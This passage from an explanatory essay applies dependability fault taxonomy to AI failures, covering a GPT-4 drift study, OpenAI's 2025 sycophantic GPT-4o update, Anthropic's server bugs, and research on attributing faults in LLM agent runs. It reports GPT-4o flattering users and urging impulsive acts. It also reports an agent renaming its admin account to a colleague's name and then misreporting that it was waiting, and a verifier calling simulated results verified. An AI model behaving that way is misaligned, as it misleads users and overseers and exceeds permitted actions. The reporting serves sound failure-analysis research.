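Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do with a suitable prompt) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). They argue that companies rarely repeat the expensive first stage of training, in which a model gains its abilities. Companies often repeat fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that shapes how the model uses those abilities. A sudden change between two versions is therefore more likely to be a change in behaviour than in capability.

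The revised results mostly support them. The prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step. In March its answers averaged 638 characters, but in June they averaged about four, because it skipped the steps and gave only an answer. Without that instruction, the accuracy gap between the two versions was 8.6 points instead of 32.9.

A clearer example from the same study is a task that asked how many "happy numbers" lie in a given range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually produces 1.) When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Chen and colleagues also report that this request raised accuracy by 56.6 points in March and 3.2 points in June. Subtracting these gains gives the accuracy without the request, which was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so the new version looked slightly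 better without the request even though it looked much worse with it.

None of this proves that the June version kept its ability. A model that never reasons through the steps, whatever the prompt, has lost the ability for practical purposes, and the study compared only two prompts for each task. In a talk later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor said the same evidence showed that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the ability. To establish this, someone would have to find those prompts and show that, with them, the June version answers as well as the March version did.

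For a customer, the distinction may not matter much. In the study's programming task, the June version more often wrapped its code in extra text. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a computer could run as they stood, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. Each measure is reasonable for a different user. A person can ignore the extra text, but an application that runs each answer automatically will stop working. In the classic vocabulary, the new format is an external fault for the application, and the application's inability to handle the extra text is an internal fault. The same update caused a failure for one user but not the other, which supports the view that a claim of failure must state the version and the requirement.

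### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the GPT-4 study, outsiders had to guess what OpenAI had changed. When a later update made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI itself explained what had happened.

The update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was geared towards pleasing people, including by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation) late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

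The fault appears to lie in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

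Training then produced a model that tended to agree with users, which was a dormant fault in ChatGPT. When someone described a reckless plan, the model produced an approving answer. The answer was an error until it appeared on the user's screen, when it became a failure because nothing had intercepted it.

The change counts as a failure only against some requirement, and two possible requirements lead to opposite conclusions here. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. If correct service means satisfied users, the update was a success, at least for the first few days. But OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against that document.

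OpenAI had the requirement in writing, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and the company released it anyway because the numbers were good.

The view that ties failure to a version and a current requirement fits this case best, because OpenAI could name the version, identify the rule it broke and return to a version that broke it less. The longer list of faults also explains the case fairly well, as a bad choice of reward signal. The statistical view is hard to apply, because neither account gives the rate of sycophantic answers before or after the update, or the rate OpenAI would have accepted.

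Some doubt about the cause remains. Fortune also reported that a well-known hacker had obtained the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that might have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on the Sunday to reduce the flattery, so the prompts would differ whether or not the old one had caused it. Running each version of the model with each version of the prompt would separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt.

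### The Claude incidents of August and September 2025

A few months later, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, complained that its answers had got worse. This time nobody had retrained the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the software and settings of the servers that run it.

| | Routing | Corrupted output | Compiler |
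|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long texts | A wrong setting on some servers | A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips |
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Error | A request on the wrong type of server | A high probability for a word that should be very rare | The most probable next word missing from the candidates |
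| Failure | Worse answers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious mistakes in code | Worse answers, intermittently |
| First repair | 4 September | 2 September | 4 September |

The routing bug at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

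The compiler bug is a clear example of a dormant fault. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable word sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding, so it had been providing fault tolerance without anybody knowing. Even after it was exposed, the bug appeared only under certain conditions and could vanish when engineers switched on their debugging tools.

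Detection was much slower than at OpenAI. Users complained from early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late that month. It was still adding a model to the list of those affected on 12 September, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident. With a fault rate of 0.8%, 100 random test requests would have had a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server. Anthropic adds that its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Such recovery helps users but makes tests less sensitive to the underlying faults. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

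This case strongly favours the view that the classic terms hold and only the list of faults must grow. The engineers found particular causes, removed them and saw no reason to redefine the terms. They also had a better reference for correct service than OpenAI did. Anthropic wants users to get answers of the same quality whichever hardware handles the request, so engineers can send identical prompts to two kinds of server and compare the results without knowing the ideal answers.

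The case also shows that a version number does not fully identify a system. "Claude Sonnet 4" referred to the same trained model throughout August, but the quality of its answers depended on which server handled the request. To find the cause of a failure, engineers therefore need a record that identifies the whole system, including its routing and settings.

### A trade-off that turned into a fault

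A more recent case falls between the two. In spring 2026 users again complained about Claude Code, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, all in the product built around the model. One was an ordinary bug. From 26 March to 10 April, a session that had been idle for an hour lost its earlier reasoning on every later turn instead of only once, which made the tool forgetful and repetitive.

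Another cause was Anthropic's decision on 4 March to lower the default amount of reasoning because long delays made the program look frozen. In the company's own tests, the change had made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. Users disliked it, and on 7 April the company reversed it and called it "the wrong tradeoff". In the 2004 taxonomy the change is a deliberate fault without malice, but if most users had preferred the speed, it would have been an improvement. Measuring the software could not have settled whether the change was a fault, since the dispute was about what people wanted from the program.

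The last cause was an instruction, added to the system prompt on 16 April, that told the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Meanwhile, one user, Stella Laurenzo, had measured the change from outside. She analysed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 tool uses, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files straight away (InfoQ, 2026). Her audit is good evidence that behaviour changed, but it can't by itself show how much each of the three overlapping causes contributed, whereas removing one line at a time can.

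### The comparisons that would settle the open cases

Each suspect calls for its own comparison, and most of the studies and companies above made only one or two of them.

| Suspected fault | What to compare | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Changed world | Newly trained models on old and new cases | Even a new model does worse on the new cases |
| Fragile model | Several types of model of the same age, on the same new cases | One loses much more than the others and ends up worse |
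| Missing update | An old and a newly trained model on the same new cases | The new model does better |
| The update | The versions before and after it, on the same cases and with several prompts | The later version does worse with every prompt |
| The rest of the system | The same model and prompts on different servers or settings | The quality differs |

For the 128 pairs that Vela and colleagues studied, someone would have to train a fresh model at each test date and compare its error with the old model's. Monitoring the inputs for drift can't replace this, since it doesn't measure either model's error. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would have to repeat the training several times, leaving out a different change each time, and count the sycophantic answers each resulting model gives. This would be expensive, but the same procedure exposed the harmful instruction in Claude Code.

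People can also find several faults at once without contradicting each other. Under the longer timetable, the bus company's buses run on darker streets, its old model is weak at night and its update is late. Comparing the old model with the retrained one shows that the late update made results 0.9 points worse, and comparing the old model's results by day and by night shows its weakness at night. Neither comparison is enough to determine whether the company should pay for better training, a faster update schedule or a radar, because any of the three might bring the miss rate back under 2%.

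## Can people and programs agree on where the fault lies?

When the bus company's detector misses somebody at night, one engineer may blame the training images and another the dirty lens. The company will retrain the model or buy a lens cleaner, depending on which engineer it listens to. A classification of faults is useful only if different people put the same case in the same class and can tell from the class what to repair. A class may meet only one of these conditions. Everybody can agree that a case belongs under "wrong output", for example, and still not know what to fix.

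### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two people label alike. It can mislead, because two people who label at random will also agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement. *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance if each person had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did.

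Suppose two engineers each sort 100 misses into "model" and "lens", and they agree on 86. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Each engineer blames the lens for | Both say model | Both say lens | They disagree | *p*ₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 misses | 43 | 43 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 10 misses | 83 | 3 | 14 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

In the second row, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.22. For 17 misses, at least one engineer blamed the lens, but both blamed it for only three of these. The company could not rely on them to say when the lens needs cleaning, even though they agree 86% of the time. A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, measures agreement among more than two people.

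### An error that lasted 81 turns

Any classification of faults is hard to apply to language-model agents, because they carry plans, notes and beliefs from one step to the next. An early error can therefore persist for most of a run before showing up as something that looks quite different.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

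One reader might say the fault was the decision to rename the account. Others might say it was the message to the wrong person, or the lack of a rule for when to stop waiting. All of these fit the 2004 definition of a fault as a judged or supposed cause.

Wang and colleagues apply the classic chain of fault, error and failure to the whole run, and count any violation of the task's specification as a failure. They write this specification as

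*S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*)

- *G* is the outcome the agent has to achieve, here a copy of the code and a running server.
- *I* is the set of conditions that must hold wherever they apply during the run.
- *A* is the set of actions the agent is allowed to take, which here excludes changes to the user directory.
- *B* is the budget of time, steps or money.

Under this specification, the agent violated *A* when it renamed the account, long before anyone could tell that it had missed *G*. If it had then found the code and started the server, it would have completed the task but still violated the specification.

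A small model shows why it matters how long an error lasts. Suppose that at each step a healthy run has a 3% chance of developing an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If runs never recover from errors, only about one in ten survives 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive. Wang and colleagues chose these probabilities for illustration and did not measure them.

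### Agreeing on the symptom

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, reports the best-known result on agreement in this field. With six expert annotators, they studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They identified 14 failure modes, such as repeating a step, straying from the task and checking a result incorrectly, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. The categories emerged from repeated agreement studies, so the figure measures how consistently people apply definitions already revised to reduce disagreement, and newcomers might agree less.

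Most of these modes describe what a reader can see going wrong, which is closer to a symptom than a cause. Wang and colleagues assigned the same modes to failed runs whose faults they had also traced, recording the stage at which each fault arose and the kind of state it first corrupted. Each common mode covered 4 to 11 different combinations of stage and kind of state.

The label "Incorrect verification", for example, applied to 44 runs. The fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in 16, a garbled handoff between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. Even when agreement on the label is high, a developer who knows only that the check went wrong can't tell whether it should have looked up the source of a claim, tested a belief against the environment or compared the task with the user's original request.

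Agreement tends to be weaker when people have to infer more. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged failed runs by groups of agents. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.398 on whether the agents had failed to ground their shared information, for instance by stating counts without confirming them. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models used as judges could also disagree on the detailed cause of a failure, even with identical inputs and definitions. But those judges received only the system's final response and the correct answer, from which few people could find a cause either.

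These studies used different runs and different questions, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the difference between symptoms and causes.

### Where the errors entered

Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault whose effects reached the failure.

| Kind of fault | Runs |
|---|---|
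| A wrong decision, although the information was adequate | 40 |
| An invented fact, result or check | 25 |
| A misread or ignored observation | 10 |
| A garbled handoff between agents | 8 |
| A problem with a tool's interface | 7 |
| A defective task description | 4 |
| A problem in the environment | 1 |

The faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run in the larger collection. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the agents' understanding of the task, such as a plan or a belief about what a web page showed.

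In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence of the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. One verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief that had made the old one fail.

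The study also examines which controls would have reached each fault. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored would have reached 74% of the cases, a task contract fixed at the start 67%, checking beliefs against the environment 43%, and a rule for ending stalled runs 40%. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it from there.

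These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, using a separate instance for each, and the study doesn't report agreement between human annotators. Nobody reran the agents with any of the controls in place. All 95 runs had also failed, so the study can't show how often an independent judge would interrupt a run that was going well.

### The earliest mistake and the decisive one

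In 88 of the study's runs, human annotators had already marked a "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues placed the fault at that step in 40 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11.

Much of this disagreement arises because the groups asked different questions. Suppose an agent writes a false assumption into its plan at step 3 and acts on it at step 6. Step 3 is the earliest deviation, but correcting step 6 might also save the run. Every cause has a further cause, so annotators need to know how far back to trace a failure before anyone can measure their agreement.

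People can agree fairly well if they have a rule for locating the fault. In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and keystrokes. Annotators had to trace each failure back to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake, ignoring steps that inherited an old one. They also chose one of five categories, such as perception or task reasoning, and one of 30 subtypes.

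Two annotators labelled 204 failed runs. Before discussion, they agreed on the step in 85.8% of cases, the category in 94.6% and the subtype in 85.8%. The study doesn't report kappa, but if both annotators used the categories in the same proportions as the final labels, chance agreement on the category would be about 35% and kappa about 0.92. Kappa for the subtype would be between about 0.78 and 0.86.

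That is strong agreement about causes. However, the instructions describe the annotators as verifying a diagnosis that a program had proposed. If both annotators saw the same proposal, it may have made their answers more similar.

A list of possible causes can also omit the real one. In one of the collections that Wang and colleagues used, 26 of 58 runs by one system ended when a content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators could name only an agent and a step, and in 21 of the 25 runs they named an agent other than the one the filter had stopped. Those agents may well have made mistakes too, but two annotators could agree perfectly on such labels without recording that the filter had ended the run.

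Separate records for each stage make it easier to establish what each stage did. In *ReqEvolve*, Fahim and Ferrari (2026) built a program that adds functions to itself when users ask for them. Some of its agents turn vague requests into precise criteria, others write tests and code, and a log records the input and output of every stage. Of 288 runs, 31 failed. Using the logs, they attribute 20 of the 31 failures (64.5%) to the agent that writes the code, which went wrong even when the request was clear and the criteria were right. A developer can check this attribution by comparing the agent's input with its output.

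They also had to decide what counted as a failure, because a request such as "I want to discover people to connect with" has many good answers. Before the experiment, they wrote two to four yes-or-no questions for each request, and a language model answered them for each result. They preferred this format to graded scales because earlier research had found better agreement with yes-or-no questions.

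Anyone comparing chains of causes between studies should first check whether one of the studies follows the human-error order in the ISO vocabulary. Otherwise, annotators who understand a case in the same way may seem to disagree about it.

### Programs that look for the fault

Reading long logs is slow, so researchers want programs to do it. Zhang and colleagues built a debugger in which a language model chooses steps to inspect, compares the screenshots before and after each one, and names a cause. The table shows the debugger's results using Gemini 2.5 Pro on 144 runs by an agent based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

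| | Two people, before discussion (204 runs) | Debugger against the final human label (144 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 94.6% | 53.5% |
| Subtype | 85.8% | 36.8% |
| Exact step | 85.8% | 29.2% |

The debugger got both the subtype and the step right in 19.4% of cases, the best result for any combination of models in the study. A simpler program that read the whole run at once got 11.1%. The debugger's score for the category is less impressive than it seems, because 76 of the 144 human labels were "task reasoning and control", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 52.8%. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as its model, the debugger did better on the category, at 61.1%.

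Even a program that matches the human labels may not have found the faults by following the run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a collection whose builders had inserted a mistake at a known step, so nobody had to judge where the fault lay. In one part of the collection, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the inserted mistake, so a program could have located the fault in 310 of 311 runs by picking the last step with any reasoning.

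Models trained on these labels identified the right step in at least 99.7% of cases, while GPT-4.1, without such training, did so in 58.8%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the mistake where it was. The trained models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, compared with about four for GPT-4.1. The trained models had evidently learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

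Success on faults inserted by researchers may not carry over to natural ones either. On a second collection, a simple classifier that used only the words of one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, at 50.3% each. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the inserted faults but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%. GPT-4.1 is therefore the better choice of the two for a developer dealing with natural faults.

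The scoring method also matters. On a third collection, a rule that blamed every agent in the conversation scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Letting a program write the classes

The disagreement might come from making a program use categories that people invented. Zhang and colleagues therefore let a program build its own taxonomy from scratch. It diagnosed one failed run at a time, and after each run it could reuse, add, redefine or split a subtype, or merge several. They repeated this with the same pool of runs in four random orders.

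No two of the resulting taxonomies shared a subtype name. The only order that covered all 144 runs ended with 40 subtypes, and the number was still rising. There was some agreement despite the different names. When another model translated the results into the human taxonomy, each order had recovered between 15% and 28% of the human subtypes, and the four together had recovered about 40%.

A company that used such a taxonomy could end up with different classes of fault depending on which failure it examined first. It could not compare its counts with another company's, or even with its own if it started again. However, the experiment doesn't establish that the order alone caused the differences. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the study reports no repeat of the same order to show how much the taxonomies differ when the order stays the same. In addition,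 the other three orders stopped after 47 to 55 runs.

### Repairing the cause and running again

Two people can agree on a cause and both be wrong. In AIODC's case study, the annotators agreed well on some doubtful labels. A better test is to repair the supposed cause, rerun the system and see whether the failure goes away, as Jahangirova and colleagues did with benchmark faults.

Zhang and colleagues returned the agent to a point just before the diagnosed mistake, gave it a diagnosis with a suggested correction, and let it continue. They tested every kind of help on the same 144 failed runs.

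| Help given to the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| A record of the earlier steps only | 20 (13.9%) |
| The agent's own diagnosis | 22 (15.3%) |
| The debugger's diagnosis | 41 (28.5%) |
| The debugger's diagnosis, with a memory of past cases | 43 (29.9%) |
| The human diagnosis | 46 (31.9%) |

The first row is an essential comparison because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without any diagnosis. About 20 of the 46 successes in the last row might have happened without the human diagnoses. The remaining difference is too large to be chance, and it is the best evidence in any of these studies that the named causes had something to do with the failures.

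The quality of each diagnosis is harder to judge. The prompts differed in format as well as content, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the benefit may come from how the help was written. A stricter test would include a plausible but wrong diagnosis in the same format. Zhang and colleagues also had a judge count the runs in which the agent avoided its original mistake, but those counts are difficult to interpret. In four of these five rows, the number of runs said to contain a new critical mistake equals the number of completed tasks.

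The debugger's diagnoses helped almost as much as the human ones, although they rarely matched them on both subtype and step. There may be several places to break the chain and save a run. Similarly, Xu and Gao note that their own scores count a judge as wrong if it blames a different step that is also valid. A useful correction may matter more than the class to a developer who only wants the agent to finish its task, while agreement on the class matters more to somebody who counts faults across many runs to decide where to spend money.

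Even with the human diagnosis, 98 of the 144 runs failed again. The diagnoses may still have been right, because the agent may have ignored the advice or made a new mistake, and a run can have more than one fault. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that also led to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs.

The other studies provide less evidence of this kind. Wang and colleagues only judged which controls would have helped. When Fahim and Ferrari removed the stage of their program that clarifies requests, successful runs fell from 257 to 163 of 288. This shows that the stage prevents failures, but doesn't test their diagnosis of the 31 runs that failed with the stage in place. Xu and Gao also mention DoVer, a debugging method by Ma and colleagues that edits the blamed step and reruns the agents from there.

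Researchers can rerun an agent in a sandbox because they can restore everything it touched, but not once it has sent a real message or made a real payment. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action touched a shared or outside system, so those runs would have been comparatively easy to repeat. If an agent has already acted on such a system, an investigator may have to test the supposed cause in a simulation and then argue that the simulation is close enough to what happened.
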